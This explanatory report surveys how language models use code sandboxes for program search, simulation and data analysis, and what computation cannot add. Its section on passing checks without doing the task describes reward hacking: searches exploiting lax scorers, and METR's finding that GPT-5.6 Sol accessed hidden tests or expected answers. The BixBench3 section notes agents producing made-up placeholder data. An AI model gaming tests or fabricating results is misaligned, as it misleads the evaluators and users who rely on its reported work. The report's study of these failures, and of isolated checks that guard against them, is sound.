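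Google DeepMind's FunSearch made this approach well known in 2023. One of its problems was to find as large a cap set as possible. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, chosen from a grid with many dimensions and three positions along each axis, where lines can wrap around the edges. A computer can easily check a proposed set, but there are far too many sets to try them all. FunSearch found new large cap sets by searching for short programs that build them.

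When answers can be checked exactly, a low success rate mainly means that the search needs more computation. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, criticises FunSearch because only 4 of its 140 runs reached the published cap-set result. But at that rate, 100 runs would include at least one success about 94 percent of the time, and anyone could confirm the resulting set.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, extended FunSearch's method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. FunSearch rewrote one Python function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite files of several hundred lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models.

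In most of their experiments, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to write programs that search for an answer themselves. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the quality of what it found. Asking a model for a new program is slow and expensive, but that program can then examine millions of candidates in the sandbox at little further expense.

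Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. The system also arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere without overlapping, a new record. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

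The engineering results matter more in practice, but they are harder for outsiders to confirm than the matrix algorithm, which any mathematician can check. Google DeepMind, the source of all the figures, reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reports that another result sped up a frequently used part of the software for training Gemini by 23 percent and cut total training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, adds that a network for planning electricity grids now finds workable solutions in over 88 percent of cases, up from 14 percent.

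People still contributed a great deal. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but they got better results when the user was an expert in it. In one experiment, they asked AlphaEvolve for a special set of points in a grid of q² points that left out as many points as possible. At first it left out roughly q log q. Once they told it that about q^1.5 was possible, it reached that order of size immediately. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

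People may also need to interpret the result. In *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), a mathematician recalls that AlphaEvolve produced a much better program overnight and that people then had to work out what it meant.

### Successors to AlphaEvolve

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduces TTT-Discover, probably the most successful of the 2026 methods for problems with a numerical score. TTT-Discover trains its model during the search, using the scores of its earlier attempts at the same problem, whereas AlphaEvolve's language models stay the same throughout a search. TTT-Discover set new records on almost every problem its developers tried, in mathematics, programming contests, biology and software for graphics processors, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

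TTT-Discover makes 25,600 attempts per problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that it got better results than the best of 25,600 attempts by a model without its training, so the number of attempts alone doesn't explain its success. An offline sandbox isn't enough to use this method, because commands inside the sandbox cannot retrain a model that runs outside it.

Simpler searches need no such access. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a search that runs from a single Python script. The script keeps only the best program so far, prompts a model for one improvement per round, and checks each result with an independent program. The search broke ten circle-packing records for $28 in total. The script downloads the current records from a website to use as targets, but the search could run offline if a user supplied them in a file. *CodeEvolve* (2025),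 an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

Another successor, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, searches for complete proofs. A language model proposes steps, Lean checks them, and an evolutionary algorithm selects which lines of argument to pursue. According to a Cuban news report, Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas*, the system solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

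Those success rates, about 3 and 9 percent, would be nearly useless without a reliable checker. With Lean, failed attempts use computing time but don't end up among the results. Critics replied that people had to supervise the translation into Lean, and that some solutions were already in the literature or answered reworded versions of the problems. Lean cannot detect either kind of solution, because it checks only whether a proof establishes the formal statement it was given.

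### Which problems have a reliable scorer

*EvoMaestro* (2026) names two conditions for this kind of search. The solution must take the form of a program, and another program must be able to score it safely and with sufficient reliability. Some kinds of task meet the second condition much better than others:

| Task | What a program can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation, pack circles, find a matrix algorithm | Every condition | Conditions that the user forgot to state |
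| Prove a formal theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the theorem matches the original question |
| Make a program faster | Running time, and output on test cases | Errors on untested inputs |
| Fix a bug | Behaviour that the tests cover | Everything else the program should do |
| Find a pattern in data | Fit to the data in the sandbox | Whether the pattern holds in new data |
| Choose a medical treatment or a policy | Very little | Whether it works |

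Some software flaws are also quick to check for, because a program run in the sandbox visibly fails when an input triggers one. A medical treatment or a policy can't be checked this way, because nothing in the sandbox responds as a patient or a society would. A model can build a substitute, such as a simulation or another language model acting as judge, but the search then optimises for the substitute's results rather than real ones.

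A system called The Little Scientist wrote an algorithm for finding the short DNA sequences that particular proteins bind to. Techno-Science's *An AI invents algorithms by following the scientific method* reports that the algorithm averaged 0.842 across 132 proteins, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool. The score measures agreement with existing laboratory data, which may contain errors or differ from what a biologist studies next.

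The form of the score matters as well as its accuracy. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a puzzle about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches. The search was faster and more successful when they scored arrangements by the distances between cylinders instead of the number of touching pairs. Counting pairs gives two cylinders that nearly touch no more credit than two that are far apart. They also found that AlphaEvolve does best when a solution needs the right combination of known ideas, and that it is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

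### Passing the check without doing the task

The equation at the start of this section shows how a check can go wrong. If the checking program doesn't require both numbers to be greater than zero, it will accept x = 1 and y = 0, which is useless. If it tolerates an error of 2 to allow for rounding, it will accept x = 29,718 and y = 3,805, which is wrong because x² − 61y² is then −1 instead of 1. Both pairs are much smaller than the true solution, so a search that starts from small numbers will find them first.

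The earlier calculation assumed that wrong answers pass the check at a fixed rate. A search can make the problem worse because it keeps whatever scores highest. If one candidate in ten thousand exploits a mistake in the scorer and one in a million is a real improvement, the first apparent success will be false about 99 percent of the time. An evolutionary search will then produce variations of the false success.

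Georgiev and colleagues saw this in their experiments and call it a "cheating phenomenon". For example, some problems required a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test only a finite number of points, so a search can find functions that are positive at every tested point and negative in between. This requires no intent to cheat, because such functions score well and the search keeps what scores well.

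A capable agent can also examine the system that tests it and find a weakness. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

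METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. On its standard harness, it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In some cases the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

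| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting an attempt that involved cheating as a failure gives the model no credit for a task it might have solved honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR concluded from other evidence, including test scores from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication,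 but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a sandbox adds. A model that can run code can inspect files and probe the test environment, while a model limited to text can only submit an answer. If testers give credit for successful cheating, they will overstate both the score with the sandbox and the amplification. If they count every cheating attempt as a failure, they may understate the amplification.

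Testers can reduce the problem by keeping the final check away from the model. In the bug-fixing experiments of Lin and colleagues, the official scoring software copied each finished fix into a clean container and ran its own tests there. AlphaProof Nexus rejects proofs that use commands that skip Lean's checks. Anyone who receives an answer can also repeat the check on another computer. Checking the equation takes one line of code with exact whole-number arithmetic, while checking a change to a large program requires tests from someone who knows what the program is supposed to do.

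## Simulation and data analysis without new observations

A model can use a sandbox to study things outside it. It can write a program that simulates a thrown ball or a card game and run it under many conditions, and it can analyse measurements that someone has uploaded. The results may be new to everyone, even though no new observations enter the sandbox while the programs run.

### Errors that more runs remove, and errors they don't

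A simulation needs rules, written as code, and inputs to start from. The model runs the program, records the outcome, changes the inputs and runs it again. Suppose a person wants to know how far a machine throws a ball on average. It throws at 45 degrees, and its speed varies around 20 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1. In a vacuum, over flat ground, a ball launched at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of

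R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where g is 9.81 m/s². At 45 degrees sin(2θ) equals 1, so one line of Python simulates a million throws:

`print((numpy.random.normal(20, 1, 10**6)**2 / 9.81).mean())`

It prints about 40.9 metres. The last digits change from run to run because the speeds are random, and the typical size of this random error is

standard error = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of a single throw's range and n is the number of throws. Here s is about 4.1 metres, so an average over 100 throws is typically off by 0.41 metres and an average over 10,000 throws by 0.041. Each further correct digit takes a hundred times as many runs.

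Now suppose the person misread the manual, and every speed in the program is 10 percent too high. Range depends on the square of the speed, and 1.1² is 1.21, so every simulated throw lands 21 percent too far. The average comes out near 49.5 metres, and single throws vary by 4.9 metres:

| Simulated throws | Typical random error | Error from the wrong speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.49 m | 8.6 m |
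| 10,000 | 0.05 m | 8.6 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 m | 8.6 m |

With a million throws, the average is precise to half a centimetre but wrong by more than eight metres. A reader who mistakes the random error for the total error will trust the average far too much. A missing rule causes the same kind of error as a wrong input, and this program leaves out air resistance in every run.

Varying the inputs shows how much the range depends on speed, though it can't reveal the true speed. If the model tries average speeds from 18 to 22 metres per second, the range goes from about 33 to 49 metres. The model can then report that speed is the input to measure, since a 1 percent error in speed changes the range by about 2 percent. Somebody has to throw real balls to find the mistake. Four throws would probably be enough, because their average would have a random error of about two metres and the prediction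 would be off by eight or more.

The model also has to read the simulator's output, which can be much longer than is useful. A two-second collision computed in steps of a thousandth of a second produces 2,000 lists of positions and speeds. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) builds on earlier evidence that language models reason better about high-level events than about such raw lists. Its method learns code that detects these events in the output, and the language model then reasons about the events.

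### Mind's Eye

In *Mind's Eye*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) connected language models to MuJoCo, a physics engine (a program that calculates how objects move and collide). They wrote a test with 39 kinds of question about objects that fall, slide or collide, such as which of two baseballs lands first if one is heavier. A small language model translated each question into a scene for MuJoCo. MuJoCo simulated the scene, and a program turned the result into a one-sentence hint, for example that both balls take the same time to fall. The main model then answered the question with the hint in its prompt.

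Liu and colleagues also tried hints about the wrong property, such as acceleration when the question asked about velocity, and hints that were simply false. These are the scores for GPT-3, a leading model of the time:

| Hint | Accuracy, no worked examples | Accuracy, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| Correct simulation result | 51.9% | 84.2% |
| Result for the wrong property | 30.4% | 54.3% |
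| False result | 24.6% | 39.6% |

Hints with false simulation results removed almost the entire gain, so the model was using the content of the hints. Correct results also compensated for a much smaller model size. A version of GPT-3 less than a hundredth as large scored 46.7 percent with hints and five examples, above the full model's 38.2 percent without them.

The test favored the method, though. MuJoCo also produced the answer key, so the scores measure agreement with MuJoCo, not with how real baseballs move. The hint often nearly stated the answer, and Liu and colleagues had trained the translating model on 200,000 examples built from templates for the same 39 tasks. The experiment shows that a model can use a correct simulation result, but gives little evidence of whether it can set up a correct simulation of something unfamiliar.

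Some recent models do badly when they predict physical events without simulating them. *PhysMind* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a video as an executable scene to answer questions about it. For comparison, its developers gave the questions directly to Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model that accepts video. On one set of physics questions, Qwen scored 48.96 percent, the same as random guessing.

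### Programs that stand for an environment

A newly invented game has no ready-made engine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two ways a language model can deal with such a game. The model can act as the simulator, predicting in text what each move leads to, or it can write a simulator in code and run it later. A system called WorldCoder takes the second approach. It writes a Python program that predicts the effects of actions, and revises the program when the predictions don't match what has happened.

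When a model predicts many moves in text, errors build up, as they do in long calculations. A correct program avoids this, but a faulty rule in a program causes the same mistake every time it applies, as in the example of the simulated machine with the wrong speed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, lists exact reproducibility and the possibility of formal checks as the advantages of code, and the need for a new program for each environment as its main drawback.

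*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark of 18 environments with written descriptions and records of play. It showed that an agent could plan successfully using programs that a language model wrote to simulate these environments.

Google DeepMind later applied the approach to games with several players, hidden cards and dice. Carter Wendelken, one of the researchers, explained the method in a talk that appears in Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a description of the rules and the records of five games played at random, then writes a Python program that computes the result of each move. Unit tests compare the program with the records, and Gemini uses the failed tests to improve it. A planner called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished program to play out many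 possible continuations, favouring moves that lead to good results.

The team tested the programs on 100 records that Gemini had not seen. For five games with no hidden information, the programs predicted 99 to 100 percent of moves correctly, even for a chess variant with invented rules. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose its own moves against the planner, the planner almost always won, except at tic-tac-toe, where nearly every game was a draw. Some of the wins were forfeits because Gemini tried an illegal move. Games with hidden information were harder. The planner clearly won three of five, and the approach failed throughout at gin rummy, which has long games and a complicated state.

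A system like this could run offline because it gets all its information about the game from the rules and the five records, and the rest of its work is computation.

### Saving observations by simulating

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games, the player sees a grid of symbols and has to work out the rules and the goal from the effects of its own moves. The score compares the number of moves with a human baseline, so every experiment in the real game adds to the count, while a simulated one does not.

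In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) built an agent that writes a Python program to model each game. After every change to the program, the agent is supposed to replay all its past moves in it and compare the predicted grids with the real ones. The agent plans inside the program, then makes the planned moves in the game one at a time. If the real grid differs from the prediction, the run stops and the agent has to revise its rules. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12 percent on the 25 public games and completed 15. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29 percent and completed eight.

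That experiment couldn't show which parts of the design mattered, so Rodionov separated them two months later in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Each row of the table adds a requirement to the row above. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| What the agent had to do | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
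|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a written description of the game | 34.2 | 40.7 | 58.9 | 72.5 |
| Also keep a program that simulates it | 33.5 | 44.7 | 51.2 | 69.7 |
| Also simplify the program repeatedly | 30.6 | 53.1 | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| Also test it against all past observations | 39.2 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

Requiring agents to maintain a simulator did not reliably help, and it lowered the score with GPT-5.5. Agents given the full set of requirements scored highest in every column, but they used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens (weighted by price) as with the written description. They also received ready-made templates and test programs, so their lead isn't due to testing alone. Each agent played each game only once, so differences of two or three points could easily be luck.

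All four agents could run Python, so these results don't measure the value of running code. An agent with only a written description could still write a short script when it needed one. The experiment suggests that a capable agent can often judge for itself when a simulation is worth writing.

In a later pair of runs using GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, an agent with a written description and an agent with a tested simulator both completed all 183 levels. The agent with the description needed 10,111 moves and the agent with the simulator needed 7,758, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. The simulator therefore saved about a quarter of the real moves, but the agent with it used more than three times as many tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games became public and may have seen them in training, so both agents may have done better than they would on unfamiliar games.

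A program can match every past observation and still be wrong. If the player has never touched a red square, a program that treats red squares as harmless and one that treats them as deadly will both pass the replay test, and the player has to touch one to find out which program is right.

### Analysing supplied files

Data analysis also begins with observations that someone else made. The language model usually inspects the file, cleans it, fits a statistical model, plots the results and checks them. If it skips the inspection, errors in the data can make every later step wrong. For example, the average blood pressure in a spreadsheet of 200 patients might come out at 173, which would be alarming, but a list of the values shows that ten of them are exactly 999. Without those ten, the average is 130.

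A plot would have shown the same problem as ten points far above the rest. After cleaning the data, the model might fit a line relating blood pressure to age, look for patterns in the errors, and test the line on patients it had held back. The value 999 probably marks a missing reading, but none of these steps can confirm this. If the readings are missing because those patients were too ill for the test, an average of 130 may not describe the whole group, and the file doesn't contain the information needed to correct it.

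FutureHouse, a research organisation, and its collaborators introduced BixBench in 2025 to test how well agents analyse real biological data. According to *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), version 1.5 has 54 analysis scenarios with 205 open-ended questions in total. An agent receives the data files and has to answer each question with a result such as a gene or a count of genetic variants.

Scores have risen quickly. The highest score found is 82.4 percent, or 169 of the 205 questions, which the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) claims for its own system, built on the open model Kimi-K2.6. The same report puts the next best system at about 75 percent and several earlier ones between 30 and 42 percent. It took the other systems' scores from their developers' reports, so the conditions may differ. Bioinfoysis could search the web, so its score doesn't show what an offline system would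 achieve.

The developers tested Bioinfoysis with parts removed, keeping GPT-5.4 as the model. The complete system scored 79.0 percent. It scored 56.6 percent without its memory of earlier steps and results, and 42.4 percent without its library of 78 "skills", which are written procedures for common analyses. A different agent built on GPT-5.4 reached 73.2 percent, so the drop to 42.4 percent probably reflects both the value of the procedures and the fact that the system was designed around them. An offline sandbox can store these procedures as files.

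Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may be correct. The Bioinfoysis team audited BixBench and found questions with several valid interpretations, and official answers that depend on unstated choices, such as which samples to leave out. A perfect score would partly reflect luck in guessing those choices.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is much harder. It gave agents the raw data, the research goal and a description of the methods from each of 20 published studies, and had them redo the analysis. The agents had to produce 138 files in all, such as tables of gene activity. A program compared each file with the published one and gave credit if the match was close enough to preserve the main biological meaning. Koch and colleagues set the pass mark using expert ratings of 25 of the files.

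The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48 percent of the files on average, and three others scored 46 or 47 percent. An attempt took an average of 6.8 hours, used 102 million tokens and cost $43, though the most expensive cost $525. Models averaged about 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 GB of raw data and 0.10 on larger ones. They did worst on files that needed three or more successive analyses, where an early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

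The lowest-scoring agents often gave up early or kept repeating a failing command. Some produced made-up or placeholder data. A user who sees only a finished table might not notice this, so it is worth asking for the code as well.

BixBench3 measures whether an agent can carry out a prescribed analysis, since the instructions name the tools and settings. The agents didn't have to decide what was worth studying. They also had filtered internet access, which let them download software and general reference data but blocked the original papers. An offline version would need the software and reference data in the sandbox from the start. It would also need a bigger sandbox than the one Anthropic hosts, which has a 5 GiB disk, because the smallest dataset was 7 GB.

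### Keeping a long text outside the prompt

Files can also hold text that is too long for a model to read. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a harness that stores the text in a Python variable called `context` and puts only the question and some instructions in the prompt. The model writes code to search the text and cut it into pieces. The code can also call `llm_query`, a function that sends a piece to a language model and returns the answer to the program. The method is recursive because the called model can receive its own Python session and make further calls.

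*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a working version in detail. The Python session keeps its variables between turns. The harness cuts off each code block's printed output at 20,000 characters, which discourages the model from printing the whole text.

A historian might want to know how many writers in an archive of 5,000 letters, ten million characters in total, blame the weather for a delayed ship. Reading every letter would take 500 printouts of the maximum length, or roughly 2.5 million tokens. The main model could instead write a program that selects the 300 letters containing "ship" or "cargo", sends each to `llm_query` with a yes-or-no question, and counts the yeses, so that it only has to read the total.

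That number can be wrong without any sign of it. The search misses any letter that mentions only a "brig", and if the separate calls are right 98 percent of the time, about six of the 300 answers will be wrong. The model can estimate both kinds of error by reading a random sample of letters, including some that the search rejected.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the central idea of recursive language models as solving each subproblem in a separate context and passing only the answer back to the call above it. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) used this idea before it had that name. It ran each subtask in its own Python session, which shared no variables with the session that started it and passed back a result.

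A program in an offline sandbox can't contact a language model by itself. The harness can relay the program's calls without giving the sandbox a network connection, much as one mode of Anthropic's hosted sandbox lets code call other tools. Without a relay, the model can still search the text with code and read the relevant passages itself, as in the long-document task that Cheng and colleagues described. Koch and colleagues suggest that recursive language models might also do better on BixBench3, since models have trouble staying coherent over very long records of their own work.

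### What computation cannot add

None of these methods produces new information about the world. A theorem called the data-processing inequality makes this precise. Let W be an unknown fact about the world. Let D be everything the system has to work with, which means the prompt, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the installed packages and the files. Let R be any result computed from D, with or without the help of random numbers. Then

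I(W; R) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average.

Suppose someone has flipped a fair coin in another room. If nothing in the sandbox depends on the outcome, the mutual information I(W; D) is zero, and every program guesses right half the time. Then someone uploads a note from a witness who is right 90 percent of the time. The sandbox now holds about 0.53 bits of information about the coin, and no program can guess right more than 90 percent of the time, however long it runs.

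In the theorem, packages and weights count as sources, and they can contain a lot of information. MuJoCo made GPT-3 better at physics because its developers had built in the laws of motion, which people learned through observation. The speed of a particular throwing machine is not in MuJoCo, or anywhere else in the sandbox unless someone measured it.

The inequality also leaves out how much work a computation takes. The number 1,000,000,016,000,000,063 has exactly one pair of prime factors, so in the theorem's terms anyone who knows the number has complete information about them, but hardly anyone could name them. Dividing by every odd number would take about 500 million divisions, while a good library routine finds 1,000,000,007 and 1,000,000,009 in a fraction of a second. For a suitably chosen number of 617 digits, no publicly known method would finish on any existing computer.

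Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the work into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that an observer can actually carry out. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Both terms on the right measure, in bits, how uncertain the observer remains about Y when using the best method in V. The observer has access to X only in the second term.

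Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages may contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, but an observer who can't decrypt them can't use it. If a message is equally likely to mean yes or no, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit with or without the encrypted text, so the usable information is zero. Once the message is decrypted, the remaining uncertainty is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

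Researchers disagree about how to describe this. Xu and colleagues write that it invalidates the data-processing inequality, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the measure, also calls it a violation. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information more usable. This account is clearer because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which processing never increases. Usable information is a different quantity, and processing can increase it.

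Encryption also shows the difference between not having computed something and not having observed it. A one-time pad combines a message with a secret random key of the same length. Without the key, every message of that length is exactly as likely as it was before the encrypted text was seen, so the text contains no information about the message's content for computation to extract. An ordinary cipher's output looks the same to an eavesdropper, but the cipher reuses a short key. Given enough intercepted text, only one key produces sensible messages, so the text determines their content. Trying every possible key would take far too long, but a better algorithm could reduce the computation needed.

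The same test sorts the questions in this section:

| Question | What is missing |
|---|---|
| The prime factors of a known number | Computation |
| The average range if the speed really is 20 m/s | Computation |
| How many uploaded letters blame the weather | Computation, including reading |
| The machine's true speed | A measurement |
| Whether red squares are deadly in an unexplored game | A move in the game |
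| Why ten blood-pressure readings are missing | Whoever recorded the data |

The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* compares GPT-5.5 on its own with GPT-5.5 inside the Bioinfoysis system. On questions about DNA sequences, such as what share of a sequence consists of the bases G and C, the model's score rose from 64.75 percent to 75.0 percent with the system. On questions about facts stored in biological databases, its score rose from 7.8 percent to 37.2 percent with the system, which could retrieve the records. An offline sandbox could help with the sequence questions, but it would help with the database questions only if someone had copied the databases into it.

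More input can also make a prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* notes that the usable information in a single case is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. A false simulation result provides negative usable information when it leads a model to abandon a correct answer.

It is often hard to tell in advance how much existing information could still yield. Koch and colleagues cite Kosmos, a system that combines data analysis with literature searches, which produced seven discoveries in fields from neuroscience to materials science. Several of these researchers built Kosmos, so this isn't an independent assessment. The best evidence is that three of the discoveries matched findings that other scientists had reached separately and had not yet published or had released only as preprints. This suggests that analyzing existing data and literature can reach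 results that researchers had only just found.

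## How much the sandbox adds in controlled comparisons

To separate the effect of running code from the effects of extra text and downloads, researchers would run the same model on the same tasks under four conditions:

| Condition | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Text only | Starting point |
| Text only, with as many tokens as the code runs use | Extra writing |
| Offline code sandbox | Running code and keeping files |
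| Code sandbox with a network | Downloads and live information |

Each of the main studies leaves out at least one condition. Cheng and colleagues compared text with a connected sandbox. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, compared text with code but gave the models no search tool. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, did the same with the code interpreters that AI companies host. None gave the text-only model extra tokens to match the number the same model used with code.

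A comparison that measures the sandbox's effect also has to keep the rest of the harness the same, because other harness changes can affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness and 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own, which kept the model's reasoning between steps and summarised old text instead of cutting it off, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

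### Seven models in a sandbox with internet access

Cheng and colleagues gave seven models the same tasks with and without a sandbox, with no extra training. The mathematics set was AIME 2025, with 16 attempts at each problem. The other sets were 650 undergraduate physics problems, 450 multiple-choice questions in chemistry and 500 in medicine, 100 questions about long sets of documents, and 300 tasks with exact instructions to follow. Each cell gives the text-only score, then the sandbox score, in percent:

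| Model | Mathematics | Physics | Instructions | Long documents | Chemistry | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 59.3 → 72.0 | 60.5 → 61.8 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 37.0 → 38.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 71.3 → 78.3 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 55.8 → 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 60.3 → 74.7 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 |
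| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 73.0 → 61.3 | 52.3 → 58.5 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 26.2 → 28.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | 90.2 → 94.4 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 65.0 → 68.7 | 60.3 → 61.8 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 40.4 → 35.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 34.7 → 40.3 | 24.6 → 23.9 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 14.4 → 18.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 33.7 → 29.0 | 8.6 → 10.5 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 10.2 → 9.4 |

Excluding the small Qwen3-4B, the models gained an average of 8.2 points in mathematics, about 5 in both physics and instruction following, 4.3 in chemistry and 2.0 on long documents, but lost 0.4 in biomedicine. In Cheng and colleagues' table, GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine, Kimi-K2 lost 5.0 in biomedicine, and MiniMax-M2 lost 11.7 in instruction following, although they write that strong models gained in every domain.

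Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. With 450 questions, two chemistry scores near 80 percent can easily differ by two or three points by chance, so the gains of 0.5 and 1.1 points are not evidence of a benefit. The physics result is more convincing because all seven models improved.

Generating more tokens doesn't explain all of the gains. On most tasks, both conditions had the same cap of roughly 65,000 tokens, which in the sandbox also covered program output. In a separate test on the same benchmarks, Kimi-K2 used 42 percent fewer tokens on mathematics with the sandbox, and MiniMax-M2 used 7 percent fewer. Both scored higher with the sandbox. Qwen3-Coder's 15.5-point gain is harder to interpret, because the model used about four times as many tokens with the sandbox (10,400 per problem instead of 2,500).

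Longer reasoning doesn't help with every kind of problem. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues made models reason for longer before writing code by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with a word such as "wait". This improved results on mathematics, ordering and optimisation problems, but had mixed effects on spatial, logical and search problems.

The comparison also changed the prompt, which in the sandbox encouraged models to derive their answers by running programs and to put the result in a file. The differences therefore measure the combined effect of the sandbox and these instructions. That might matter in biomedicine, where writing a program is of little use if the model can already recall the answer.

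### What would remain without the network

Every sandbox run had internet access, so the offline gain has to be inferred from what the models did. Cheng and colleagues searched the models' commands for patterns. For example, they counted a loop of more than 100 steps as computation, and a web request or a software installation as use of external resources.

The stronger models used computation in 43.4 percent of their mathematics turns. These problems are self-contained, so the gain would probably remain without network access. Lin and Xu's experiments with Python on similar problems support this. Undergraduate physics problems rarely need outside information either.

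The gains in following instructions also seem likely to hold offline. In one task, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and shared no words. Its first attempt had sentences of 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them contained "the". The model then used a program that would run offline to combine sentence templates, and found 363 combinations that met both conditions.

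It is less certain that the gains in chemistry would hold offline. Chemistry had the highest use of external resources, at 18.4 percent of turns, and MiniMax-M2's gain of 14.4 points might depend on downloaded software. But the 18.4 percent figure overstates the need for a network, because it also counts any use of specialist libraries such as RDKit, a chemistry package. An offline sandbox could have RDKit installed from the start.

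Going offline would also keep a model from inflating its scores by finding the answers to published problems on the internet. Cheng and colleagues reworded the problems to prevent this and checked a sample of runs by hand, but those measures don't rule it out.

### Long documents in files

On the long-document questions, the text-only models had about 100,000 tokens of documents in their prompts, while the models with a sandbox had the documents as files. To separate the effect of the files from that of the sandbox, Cheng and colleagues also tested the models with a sandbox and the documents in the prompt. The seven models averaged 47.6 percent with text only, 35.6 percent with a sandbox and the documents in the prompt, and 49.6 percent with a sandbox and the documents in files.

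The 14-point advantage of files over the prompt is a misleading measure of what files add. It comes mostly from two models that did very badly when they had both a sandbox and a long prompt. Claude scored 60.5 percent with text only, 11.9 percent with the sandbox and long prompt, and 61.8 percent with files. DeepSeek's scores followed the same pattern, while GPT-5 scored about 66 percent in all three conditions. Claude and DeepSeek probably did badly because the whole exchange had to fit within 131,072 tokens, and the documents left only about 30,000 for everything the model and its programs wrote.

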